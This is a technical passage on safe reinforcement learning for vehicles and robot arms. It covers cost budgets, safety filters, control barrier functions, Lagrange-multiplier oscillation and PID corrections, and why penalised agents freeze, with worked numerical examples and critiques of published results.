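All three policies meet an average budget of 1. A rule that damage may exceed 10 on at most 0.5% of trips rejects the second but accepts the third, whose accidents are four times worse. A limit of 5 on the tail rejects both. But tail risk takes a lot of data to measure. In 1,000 test drives, the third policy would average only two or three accidents, and about 8% of such tests would have no accidents.

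Limiting tail risk adds little to an ordinary cost budget if the cost only records whether a collision happened. For a collision probability p below 5%, the average cost of the worst 5% of trips is p / 0.05, so limiting that average to 0.2 is the same as setting an ordinary budget of 1%. A designer who specifically wants to rule out severe crashes needs a cost that reflects severity, such as impact speed.

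Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested a method that limits the expected *excess*, the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the budget. For example, the agent that alternates between four lava touches and none meets a budget of 2 on average but has an average excess of 1. In a Safety Gymnasium task where a simulated car drives to a goal, a version trained to limit average cost kept its mean just below the budget, but individual episodes often exceeded it, sometimes by more than double. The version trained to limit the excess reduced the excess to almost zero and lost relatively little reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that their method beat every baseline on all 16 navigation tasks they tried. The method also accepts a new budget after training, so the designer can see how much reward the agent would give up under a stricter limit before choosing one.

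The strictest option is to require every episode to stay within budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an approach by Sootla and colleagues that adds the remaining budget z to the state and changes the reward:

reward = r if z ≥ 0, and −∞ if z < 0

This is an ordinary reward on a larger state, so a single reward can express a hard limit. If no collisions are allowed, however, the three-speed car has to stand still, because both ways of driving carry some risk. To let the car move under such a rule, a designer has to make collisions impossible, or at least limit them to events outside the stated assumptions.

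### Blocking an unsafe action

A safety filter checks each action before the agent carries it out. It needs to check whether the agent could still avoid a collision after the action, not just whether the action causes one immediately. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second on a slippery road, with a grip coefficient of 0.3, needs about 38 metres to stop. If a wall blocks the road 30 metres ahead, braking can no longer prevent a crash, so the filter had to act at least 8 metres earlier.

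The filter therefore needs the set of states from which the car can still avoid a collision. *Reachability analysis* finds this set by working backwards from the collision states. It starts with a set of those states and adds every state in which each available action could lead to a state already in the set. It repeats this step until the set stops growing. The remaining states are safe as long as the car chooses its actions correctly.

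Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, use a continuous version of this idea. Let h(x) be positive if the car is in a collision or skidding in state x, and negative if it has room to spare. In discrete steps, their safety value follows this rule:

V(x) = max{ h(x), min over actions of max over disturbances of V(next state) }

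V(x) is the worst future violation if the car acts as well as it can and disturbances, such as bumps in the road, are as bad as possible. A value of zero or less means the car can still stay safe.

Computing V exactly is rarely practical. Jiang and colleagues describe the situation with six numbers, and a grid with 100 values for each would have a trillion cells. They instead trained a neural network on more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by professional drivers, which they expanded to about 4.4 million samples. This makes the calculation feasible but weakens the guarantee, because the training formula uses the next recorded state and so reflects the disturbances that occurred rather than the worst possible ones.

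A *control barrier function* offers a simpler test. It is a function B of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. In discrete steps, the filter accepts an action only if

B(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · B(current state)

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose B is the car's spare stopping distance, currently 10 metres, and α is 0.2. The next step must leave at least 8 metres. The car can approach the edge more and more slowly but can't cross it. The designer has to choose B so that at least one action always passes the test. Plain distance to the wall would not work, because a fast car may have no action that keeps it from shrinking too quickly.

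When an action fails, the filter has to replace it. *Action projection* picks the closest safe action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write this as

Φ(x, u) = the ũ that minimises ½‖ũ − u‖², subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0

where u is the policy's action, ũ is a possible replacement and s(x, ũ) ≤ 0 means that the replacement is safe. If the policy chooses a throttle of 0.6 and the highest safe value is 0.2, the car applies 0.2. Actions that are already safe stay as they are.

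Projection can make learning harder. If the nearest safe throttle setting is 0.2, then 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 all become 0.2 and earn the same reward, so the agent gets no indication that 0.3 was nearly right. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, but then the designer again has to choose a penalty weight.

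Their formula also assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two safe actions is also safe. Steering around an obstacle breaks this assumption, because the car can safely pass on the left or right, but averaging the two would steer it into the obstacle. If the policy steers straight ahead, the safe actions on either side may be equally close to the policy's action, and the filter then has no unique answer. Designers usually avoid this problem by limiting the filter to a convex subset of the safe actions, which here means ruling out one side in advance.

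### A safety set as a training cost

Jiang and colleagues used their safety set as a cost for a constrained learner rather than as a filter. The cost is zero while V is zero or less and rises towards 1 as the predicted violation grows. A simulated car had to steer around a stationary obstacle on a slippery road and return to its lane. Across ten random seeds, it reached the target in all runs with the safety set, compared with 70% of runs with a cost based only on the current state.

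This result is evidence that looking ahead helped the car finish the manoeuvre, but not that it prevented collisions, because neither version hit the obstacle. The gap is also small for ten seeds. If each seed contributed one run, a gap at least as large as ten successes to seven would arise by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21).

Jiang and colleagues then drove a production car at about 15 metres per second on a surface with similar grip. Compared with a conventional planner and controller, their policy cut the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 metres per second and the peak steering angle from 11.25 to 4.96 degrees. These figures come from a single comparison, but tests on real cars are unusual in this field.

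### Letting a vision-language model name the constraints

The safe set can vary with the objects in view. A robot arm may push a soft toy aside but shouldn't touch a porcelain mug. *Vision-Language Guided Safe Dynamic Manipulation via Object-Centric Transformers* (Saxena, Kroemer and Bajcsy) presents VLTSafe, which uses a vision-language model to make this distinction.

The robot has to pull a cereal box from under another box on a cluttered table and put it in a goal area. At the start of each attempt, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, uses an image and a task description to choose one of four constraints for each object: no contact, gentle contact, any contact, or no movement above the object. It also picks the safer of two goal areas. The researchers wrote a formula for each choice beforehand, such as a minimum distance between the gripper and a mug.

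A policy trained in simulation then carries out the task with these constraints as inputs. Its training objective combines reaching the goal with avoiding violations:

the highest value, over all times t, of min{ closeness to the goal at t, smallest safety margin up to t }

The result is positive only if the robot reaches the goal without breaking a constraint on the way. The objective covers both liveness and safety, so a robot that stays still fails it. VLTSafe has no separate component that replaces unsafe actions, so strictly speaking it is a safety-trained policy, not a filter.

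In simulation with six objects, VLTSafe completed the task safely in 95.5% of attempts when every object was fragile, compared with 82% for a simpler neural network. When the constraints varied at random, the rates were 78.5% and 40.5%. With twelve objects, all fragile, VLTSafe's success rate fell by 29%.

The simulation assigned the constraints itself, so these figures measure how well the policy obeys constraints, not how well GPT-4o chooses them. On a real table, GPT-4o sensibly marked soft toys as safe to touch and mugs as fragile, but Saxena and colleagues give examples of this, not an error rate. A newer model would probably choose better, but it still couldn't express a hazard that the four constraints leave out, such as tipping over an open bottle without breaking it. The model also chooses only once, so it would miss a mug that someone put down halfway through.

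### What a filter requires in advance

"A collision is happening" is enough for a reward but not for a filter. Before the agent takes its first action, the designer has to provide:

- **A measurable definition of unsafe states.** This usually means distances, speeds or forces. An image score that changes only on contact would trigger the filter too late.
- **The current state.** The filter needs the position and speed of each relevant object. In the real-world tests of VLTSafe, a person first marked points on the objects so that software could track them.
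- **A model of what each action will do.** The stopping distance of 38 metres assumes a grip coefficient of 0.3. At 0.2, it would be 57 metres, and a filter set up for the better surface would brake 19 metres too late.
- **Limits on what everyone else might do.** A filter that assumes a cyclist could swerve at any moment will block most attempts to overtake. One that assumes they will ride straight offers no guarantee if they don't.
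- **A safe starting point.** If the car is already too close to stop or swerve, no replacement action can help.

Because of these requirements, a filter suits hazards with well-understood physics, such as a stationary obstacle on a road with known grip. The requirements are much harder to meet for a pedestrian who might step into the road. In that case, a designer may have to rely on a budget, or on a filter so cautious that false alarms stop the car from moving. A penalty or budget can also cover harms that a program can recognise after they happen but nobody can predict from a formula.

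A designer can combine these approaches, but Markgraf and colleagues note that when the filter acts as part of the environment during training, the agent may learn an unsafe policy that works only because the filter corrects its actions. A car trained this way could complete thousands of trips without a collision and then crash as soon as an engineer switched the filter off. The designer should therefore test the policy in simulation without the filter, and record how often the filter intervenes when it is on.

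## Training under a cost budget and keeping it stable

To meet a cost budget, PPO-Lagrangian lets the car drive, measures the cost, adjusts the Lagrange multiplier and updates the policy, usually for dozens of rounds. The multiplier can swing so widely that the car drives recklessly in one round and too cautiously a few rounds later.

### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO stands for proximal policy optimization, a method that improves a policy in small steps. In Tetteh and Fleming's race-track experiments, each step in contact with a barrier cost 1 and the budget was 25 per drive. One training round went like this:

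1. The current policy drives for 20,000 steps, which makes 20 drives of 1,000 steps. The program records every observation, action, reward and cost.
2. Two neural networks, called critics, predict the reward and the cost still to come from each situation. The program uses them to estimate each action's *advantage*, meaning how much more reward or cost it led to than the policy's average choice would have.
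3. The program averages the total cost of the drives and subtracts the budget. An average of 40 is 15 over.
4. The multiplier rises if the average is over the budget and falls if it is under.
5. PPO makes actions with a good combined advantage more likely and the others less likely. It gives no credit for changing an action's probability by more than 20% in the helpful direction.
6. The program retrains both critics on the new drives.

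In its basic form, the multiplier update in step 4 is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost − budget))

where η is a learning rate. The combined advantage in step 5 is

A = A_reward − λ · A_cost

Suppose overtaking earns a reward of 0.1 and raises the predicted future reward from 10 to 10.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, its reward advantage is 0.1 + 0.99 × 10.4 − 10 = 0.396. If it also raises the predicted future cost from 2 to 2.5, its cost advantage is 0.99 × 2.5 − 2 = 0.475. At λ = 0.5 the combined advantage is 0.16, so PPO makes overtaking more likely. At λ = 1 it is −0.08, so PPO makes overtaking less likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier λ a learned price of violating the constraint.

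### Constrained Policy Optimization

In each round, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the budget. It then tests the resulting step on the recorded data and shortens it until the estimates satisfy both conditions. If the current policy is already over budget, CPO concentrates on reducing cost. It doesn't carry a multiplier over from one round to the next.

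CPO is therefore designed to keep the policy within the budget in every round, while PPO-Lagrangian is designed only to get it there eventually. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. With a slow multiplier, the policy may exceed the budget many times before the penalty takes full effect.

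CPO's guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Achiam and colleagues proved that if each step solves its problem exactly, the new policy's discounted cost exceeds the budget by at most

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the policy may move, and ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the excess cost is about 1,400ε. Even if ε were only 0.1, the bound would allow an excess of 140, more than five times a budget of 25.

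In practice, CPO often exceeds its cost budget. On Tetteh and Fleming's harder track, it ended training with an average cost of 36.1 over three runs. An older benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), found Lagrangian methods the most effective on safety. Methods based on CPO kept more reward but became less safe as the robots grew more complex.

A stronger guarantee during training requires knowing something about the car before it moves. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that their method keeps expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability. The proof assumes a known limit on the error of an initial model of the car, and at least one policy that is safe however the car behaves within that limit, but a designer who starts from a randomly initialised network has neither.

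### Why the multiplier overshoots

The multiplier responds to drives that have already happened, and the policy takes several more rounds to adjust to the multiplier. By the time the cost falls to the budget, the multiplier has risen too far, and it starts to fall only once the cost is below the budget.

The fast and slow driving styles from the three-speed example, which tie at a multiplier of about 44.4, make the delay visible. Fast trips carry a 10% collision risk, slow trips 1%, and the budget is 5%. Suppose that η is 100 and that each policy update moves the share of fast trips by 25 percentage points, down if the multiplier is above 44.4 and up if it is below. Training starts with λ = 40 and fast driving on every trip:

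| Round | Fast trips | Collision risk | Multiplier after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 45 |
| 2 | 75% | 7.75% | 47.75 |
| 3 | 50% | 5.5% | 48.25 |
| 4 | 25% | 3.25% | 46.5 |
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 42.5 |
| 6 | 25% | 3.25% | 40.75 |
| 7 | 50% | 5.5% | 41.25 |
| 8 | 75% | 7.75% | 44 |
| 9 | 100% | 10% | 49 |

The multiplier passes the switching point in round 1 but keeps rising until round 3. It is still at 46.5 after round 4, when the risk is already below the budget, so the policy keeps slowing down until no fast trips remain. The reverse happens when the policy speeds up again. Between rounds 8 and 9, the multiplier's rise from 44 to 49 switches the policy from speeding up to slowing down.

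From round 6 the sequence repeats every nine rounds. The risk averages exactly 5% over each cycle, because the multiplier returns to its value at the start of the cycle only if the excesses and shortfalls cancel out. But the average doesn't describe the final policy, which depends on when the designer stops training. The car always drives slowly if training stops after round 4, and always drives fast if it stops after round 8.

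A smaller learning rate doesn't solve this. With η = 25, the car would drive fast for its first four rounds instead of one, and the risk would still swing between 1% and 10% later. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used software library for constrained learners, describes the same trade-off: a large learning rate or starting multiplier can leave the agent with little reward, while small ones can let it violate the constraint. The example exaggerates the swings, since a car with a continuous throttle could settle at a medium speed.

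### The PID correction

Stooke and colleagues recognised that the multiplier update, because it adds up past excesses, is what control engineers call an *integral* controller. Such controllers tend to oscillate when badly tuned. In one of their tasks, which gave a four-legged robot a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier rose and fell throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. The invented car shows nearly the same lag, with its multiplier peaking two rounds after its risk in a nine-round cycle.

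They added two terms to make a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past e) + K_D · (change in e))

where e is the current excess over the budget and each K is a gain that the designer chooses. The proportional term responds to the present excess, so it vanishes as soon as the cost reaches the budget. The derivative term responds to the trend, raising the multiplier when the cost is climbing even if it is still below the limit.

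In the car example, adding a proportional term with K_P = 200 keeps the risk between 3.25% and 7.75% from round 2 onwards. In round 4, when the risk first falls below 5%, the new term immediately subtracts 3.5 from the multiplier, bringing it down to 43, and the policy stops slowing down.

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues reported that PID gave the best results up to that point on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In its car task, PID had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

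### Newer comparisons

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the plain and PID updates with one based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The ADRC method estimates how much of the change in cost comes from disturbances, such as the policy's own learning, and corrects for it. It also starts the target at the current cost and tightens it smoothly to the budget, which avoids an abrupt first correction.

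They tested the three updates with four learning algorithms in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In CarPush a simulated car pushes a box to a goal, and in RacecarGoal a race car drives to one. The table shows the percentage of training spent over the budget:

| Learner and task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
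| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3, CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

PID beat the plain update in seven of the eight comparisons, and ADRC came first in all of them. ADRC nearly halved the rate for TD3 in CarPush but barely changed it in RacecarGoal. The PPO results in RacecarGoal varied by about 20 points between runs, so the nine-point gap between plain and PID there could easily be luck. Even in the best result, the agent was over budget for 29% of training, which would be unacceptable on a real road.

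Tuning still matters with ADRC, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to avoid hand-tuning. In their RacecarGoal test with PPO, changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the share of training over budget from 20% to 70%. PID was over budget for 79% of training in the same test. PID also needs tuning, and *CSPO* (2026) notes that it reduces oscillation but adds more settings. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) say that the trade-off between reward and cost depends crucially on the multiplier. As late as November 2026, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described oscillation near the constraint boundary as common.

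Ordinary training settings can matter as much as the choice of controller. On Tetteh and Fleming's harder track, PID ended with an average cost of 22.8 over three runs, and a plain multiplier with matching settings ended at 20.9 over two. Another group of plain PPO-Lagrangian runs ended at 55.8. Those runs used different seeds, a slightly different starting multiplier and 10 passes over each batch instead of 40. These averages come from very few runs, but they are a good reason to match every other setting before crediting an improvement to a new multiplier rule.

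### Large multipliers and rare costs

A large multiplier can destabilise the policy even if it has stopped oscillating. At λ = 99, a small error in the cost critic has 99 times the effect of an equal error in the reward critic, and the policy update becomes very large. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the whole objective by 1 + λ, which gives

(1 − u) · reward − u · cost, with u = λ / (1 + λ)

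This limits the size of the update, but at λ = 99 cost still gets 99% of the weight and reward 1%. The policy may lose its ability to do the task before the multiplier comes down.

Rare costs are hard to control because each round contains too few of them to measure their rate accurately. Suppose the budget is one collision in a hundred trips and the policy meets it exactly. With 20 trips per round, 82% of rounds contain no collision, so the multiplier falls and the policy learns to take more risk. When a single collision does occur, the measured rate is 5%, five times the budget, and the multiplier jumps. A faster controller makes this worse because it reacts as strongly to chance variation as to a real change in the collision rate. Even an average of ten collisions per round would require 1,000 trips. Adding a cost for near misses provides more events for adjusting the multiplier, but this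 helps only if near misses really do lead to collisions.

### When a crash ends the episode

Ending the episode at a collision can teach an agent to crash. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not observe. The full reward included a penalty that grew as the arm came within 8 centimetres of a pillar. In preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode, the policy trained without this penalty collapsed to a 100% collision rate. Hao therefore let the arm pass through the pillars in the main experiments, with a penalty of 0.2 per step.

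Hao does not analyse the collapse, but the reward probably explains it. At each step the arm lost 0.05 plus its distance from the goal in metres, so an arm stuck 0.2 metres away would lose 0.25 a step, or 20 points over 80 steps. If a collision loses 0.2 points and ends the episode, an arm that crashes immediately loses much less reward. Only an arm that has already discovered the 5-point bonus for arriving has a reason to keep going. LORD's built-in survival bonus has the opposite effect. A designer who ends episodes at a collision should therefore check whether an average step earns or loses reward.

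The same problem can affect a cost budget. If each step too close to another vehicle costs 1, a car that tailgates for 60 steps has a cost of 60, while one that tailgates for 5 steps and then crashes has a cost of about 6. Only the second car meets a budget of 25. Giving collisions their own budget would prevent this.

A bigger collision penalty was a poor substitute for the distance-based term. With the default penalty and no distance term, the arm passed within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars on average. Making the penalty 25 times larger left the gap at 9.9 millimetres, and making it 50 times larger widened the gap to 17.3. With the distance term, the gap was 47.9 millimetres. A collision penalty is the same whether the arm misses the pillar by 1 millimetre or 50, so an agent that rarely touches the pillar has little reason to move further away.

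### Penalties for correcting an action

To see how much the weight of the penalty for safety-filter corrections matters, Markgraf and colleagues tried four values with the learning algorithm TD3. These are the average returns, where values closer to zero are better:

| Task | No penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
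| Stabilising a quadrotor | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Steering around obstacles | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |

A penalty weight of 2 gave the best result for the quadrotor and the worst for the pendulum and the obstacle task. The pendulum agent almost never triggered the filter even without a penalty, so it had little to gain. The quadrotor agent triggered it about 194 times per test without a penalty and 46 times with a weight of 2. In the obstacle task, the heaviest penalty increased the corrections from 84 to 97. The shortest route there runs close to the obstacles, so the task and the penalty conflict.

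### A sentence inside the multiplier

Tetteh and Fleming tried to give the multiplier earlier information by adding CLIP's score for their negative sentences. They replaced the excess cost with

g = (average cost − 25) + 0.01 · (average negative score − 0.5)

If the images looked dangerous, g would rise and so would the multiplier, even before the cost did.

The added term was far too small to matter. The negative score averaged 0.624, so the term came to 0.01 × 0.124, or about 0.0012, which effectively tightened the budget from 25 to 24.9988. Across 8,572 training rounds, the term never exceeded 0.005, while the cost typically differed from the budget by about 15.

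The multiplier's update rule reduced the effect further. Tetteh and Fleming used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent ones. Adam's first step depends only on whether g is positive or negative, so the multiplier rose from 0.001 to 0.036 both in a MetaDrive run that began 45 over budget and in one that began 150 over. The CLIP term could have changed that step only by reversing the sign of g, and it never reversed the sign of a nonzero excess. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the recorded updates without the CLIP term, the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036.

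Increasing the weight would not have made the idea work. A weight of about 8 would tighten the budget by a full unit, but a designer could do that more easily by setting the budget to 24. Averaging over the round would still have erased the timing, since a score that rises ten steps before each collision can have the same average as one that rises ten steps after. A score that rises before collisions belongs in the cost of each step, where the cost critic can connect it to the action that caused the danger.

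### Curves to log

Most of these failures are easy to recognise during training if the program records more than reward and average cost:

| Curve | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Average cost, with the budget marked | Regular waves around the budget, or a plateau well above it |
| Multiplier | Waves that trail the cost by a quarter of a cycle, or a steady climb while the cost stays put |
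| λ / (1 + λ) | Values close to 1 while task reward collapses |
| Number of collisions per round | Long runs of zeros with isolated spikes, which the multiplier then follows |
| Share of episodes over budget | A high share although the average is within budget |
| Task reward without bonuses | A flat line while the total reward rises |
| Episode length | A sudden drop as collisions rise, if collisions end the episode |
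| Filter corrections | A count that stays high while reward improves |
| Distance travelled | A fall that matches the fall in cost |

An agent can keep its average cost under budget and still exceed the budget in many episodes. A Lagrangian baseline that Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained with a budget of 25 had an average cost of 19.2, but 29% of its episodes went over the limit. Bonuses can be just as misleading because they can inflate returns, as they did in Tetteh and Fleming's work.

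If the multiplier climbs steadily, it may be adjusting too slowly, or the budget may be impossible to meet. Training a separate agent to minimise cost alone helps to tell which. If that agent can't meet the budget either, adjusting the multiplier probably won't help.

The designer should plot each training run separately, since two runs that oscillate in opposite directions can average out to a flat line at the budget. Smoothing can also hide oscillation. OmniSafe reports cost averaged over the last 100 episodes. On Tetteh and Fleming's race track, that covers five rounds, which is more than half a cycle in the car example. If the unsmoothed cost is still swinging when training ends, the designer should test policies saved at several points in the cycle, because the last one may be the least safe.

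## Preventing the agent from standing still

An agent that stands still can look safe because its cost stays within the limit, its Lagrange multiplier falls to zero and it rarely hits anything. In the CARLA experiments for VLM-RL, the car trained with the reward that gave the lowest collision rate moved only 21 centimetres per episode.

### Why a car stays parked

The simplest cause of standing still is a reward that gives nothing for progress. If the reward consists only of a collision penalty, a parked car scores 0, the highest possible return. A perfect driver also scores 0, so longer training would give the agent no reason to drive. Huang and colleagues call staying parked a local optimum, meaning that small changes can't improve the policy although a better one exists, but under this reward no policy is better.

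A penalty can also be too large. The three-speed car parks once the penalty for a collision exceeds 600 points. Yang and colleagues warn that large negative rewards can destabilise training and leave an agent "refusing to move".

A moderate penalty may still be too large for an untrained agent. Suppose an untrained car earns 1 point a trip and crashes on half its trips. With a penalty of 20, driving scores an average of 1 − 10 = −9 and parking scores 0, so the agent learns to stop. Parking is a local optimum, because slow driving would score 5.8 at the same penalty but a parked agent gets no practice at it.

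False alarms have a similar effect to a higher penalty. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a collision on 2% of trips in which the car moves, in addition to the real collisions, and never does so when the car is parked:

| Choice | Reward | Real collisions | Recorded collisions | Score at a penalty of 100 | Score at a penalty of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
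| Drive slowly | 6 | 1% | 3% | 3 | −3 |
| Drive fast | 10 | 10% | 12% | −2 | −26 |

Standing still now has a higher expected reward than driving when the penalty is above 6 / 0.03 = 200, instead of 600. A designer who chose a penalty of 300 to stay well below the old limit would end up with an agent that doesn't drive.

A cost budget doesn't avoid the problem. With accurate detection, a 1% budget lets the car drive slowly on every trip. With the false alarms, each slow trip is counted as a 3% risk, so the car can drive slowly on only a third of trips and has to park on the rest. Its average reward falls from 6 points to 2, and its real collision risk is 0.33%, a third of what the designer would accept.

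Raising the budget to 3% would let the car drive slowly on every trip again. But if someone later fixed the detector and left the budget at 3%, the best policy would use the spare 2% to drive fast on two trips in nine.

### When every path looks blocked

The *freezing robot problem* was known long before anyone trained robots with language goals. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described it as a planning failure in which, once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. This can happen even when the robot has an excellent reason to move and an accurate collision detector.

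An agent may stand still because its predictions are overcautious. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how the areas that nearby people might enter can together block every route. Trautman and Krause argued that the problem has little to do with how accurately the robot predicts each person's path.

Suppose a corridor is 4 metres wide and five people are walking towards the robot side by side, each taking up half a metre. If they are evenly spaced, the remaining 1.5 metres is split into six gaps of 25 centimetres. A robot 60 centimetres wide can't fit through any of them, even if it knows exactly where everyone intends to walk. In practice, two people would each move aside by about 18 centimetres to let it through. A planner that predicts each person separately doesn't account for people making room.

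In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a planner that models how people and the robot make room for each other. They completed 488 runs in dense crowds. At about one person per square metre, the planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

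*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where the robot is likely to freeze and steers it around that area. Combined with a learned collision-avoidance policy, the method reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. Steering around the crowd only works if there is enough space. *L2B* (2020) notes that robots using earlier reinforcement learning methods could also freeze in crowds, and lets the robot address pedestrians so that they clear a path.

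Relying on cooperation is risky because a person who hasn't noticed the robot won't step aside. But a safety filter that assumes nobody will ever give way can stop a car at a busy junction indefinitely. A speed reward wouldn't help there, because the filter would still block the policy's commands to move.

### Rewards that stopped a car in CARLA

Huang and colleagues compared VLM-RL with other rewards in CARLA. These are the averages at the end of training, over three runs:

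| Reward | Speed (km/h) | Distance per episode (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.013 |
| LORD (negative goal) | 0.08 | 4.9 | 0.095 |
| VLM-RM (positive goal) | 0.15 | 7.5 | 0.16 |
| VLM-SR (positive goal) | 0.31 | 5.6 | 0.19 |
| RoboCLIP (positive goal) | 0.47 | 34 | 0.29 |
| LORD plus a speed reward | 18.1 | 817 | 0.92 |
| VLM-RL | 17.4 | 1,780 | 0.68 |

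The collision rates are per episode and ignore how far the car drove, which could be up to 3,000 metres, so they make the cars that hardly moved look safer. Per kilometre, LORD's car collided far more often than VLM-RL's.

LORD did well in Highway-env, where the car could not stop. In CARLA the car could stop, and its average speed fell to 0.08 km/h. The three rewards with positive goals nearly stopped the car too, so LORD's negative sentence, which gives the car nothing to aim for, does not by itself explain the problem. For instance, the car averaged 0.15 km/h with VLM-RM, Rocamonde and colleagues' method, whose reward rises as the image moves away from "a car" and towards "a car is driving safely".

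A more likely explanation is that all four rewards score what an image shows, and a single image of a car on a clear road looks much the same at 0 km/h as at 20 km/h, so neither kind of sentence reliably rewards the agent for moving. The version of VLM-RL with only a negative sentence supports this, since it kept the speed term and still reached 17 to 18 km/h.

To discourage standing still, these experiments ended the episode after 90 seconds below 1 km/h. Under the collision-only reward, this rule had no effect on the return, because a stationary agent scored 0 whether or not the episode continued. LORD's agent could lose reward when an episode ended, but probably too far in the future to matter. If the car acts ten times a second and the discount factor is 0.99, a reward 90 seconds away is discounted to about 0.0001 of its value. Adding a penalty of 100 for a timeout would then change the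 return at the start of those 90 seconds by only about 0.01. A 10-second limit would have a much larger effect, but it could also end the episode while a car was waiting properly at a red light.

### Fast cars that went nowhere

For DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues retrained these methods in 2026 in a town with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as cars. LORD's car again had a low collision rate and covered little distance, but this time its recorded speed was high:

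| Reward | Speed in training (km/h) | Distance per episode (m) | Collision rate | Speed in tests (km/h) | Distance in tests (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 15.2 | 14 | 0.083 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| LORD | 15.8 | 111 | 0.063 | 0.36 | 4.1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that LORD's agent avoided collisions during training by "suppressing movement", which is hard to reconcile with its reported mean speed of 15.8 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 111 metres in about 25 seconds. An episode that ends under the standstill rule lasts at least 90 seconds, in which a car averaging the same speed would travel nearly 400 metres. Variation between runs doesn't explain the mismatch either. Given the reported mean and standard deviation, even the slowest of LORD's three runs must have averaged more than 4 km/h.

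If the speed and distance describe the same episodes, most of them ended early for some other reason. Collisions account for only about 6%. The remaining rule ended an episode when the car was more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane, so the car may have driven off course.

LORD's reward would have done little to prevent this. When VLM-RL's car left the road in an earlier example, its similarity to the collision sentence fell. LORD's reward is 1 minus that similarity, so leaving the road could have briefly raised the reward before the episode ended.

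In the 2024 results, a car trained with a hand-written reward that Huang and colleagues call Chen-SAC averaged 19.9 km/h, covered 148 metres per episode and had a collision rate of 0.12. They took this as a sign that the reward put too much emphasis on speed, but they attributed LORD's similar numbers in the retest to too little movement.

The averages may also cover different data. Huang and colleagues describe training curves in which the collision-only car becomes nearly stationary, but the table lists its speed as 15.2 km/h. They describe DriveVLM-RL as completing 1.5 to 2 routes per episode in the same curves, but the table lists 3.97. If the speed and distance averages come from different parts of training, dividing distance by speed doesn't give the length of an episode.

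The test results look much more like freezing. LORD's car averaged 0.36 km/h and completed no routes. The difference between training and testing could come from soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that trained DriveVLM-RL, if LORD's agent used it too. SAC rewards a policy for varying its actions, so if the reward barely depends on what the car does, the policy stays close to random. Random throttle and steering would move the car and soon take it out of its lane. Tests often use the policy's average action instead, and an average throttle near zero would leave the car parked. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why LORD's car also crawled during training in 2024. Counting the episodes that ended in a collision, a standstill or a lane departure would mostly answer the question.

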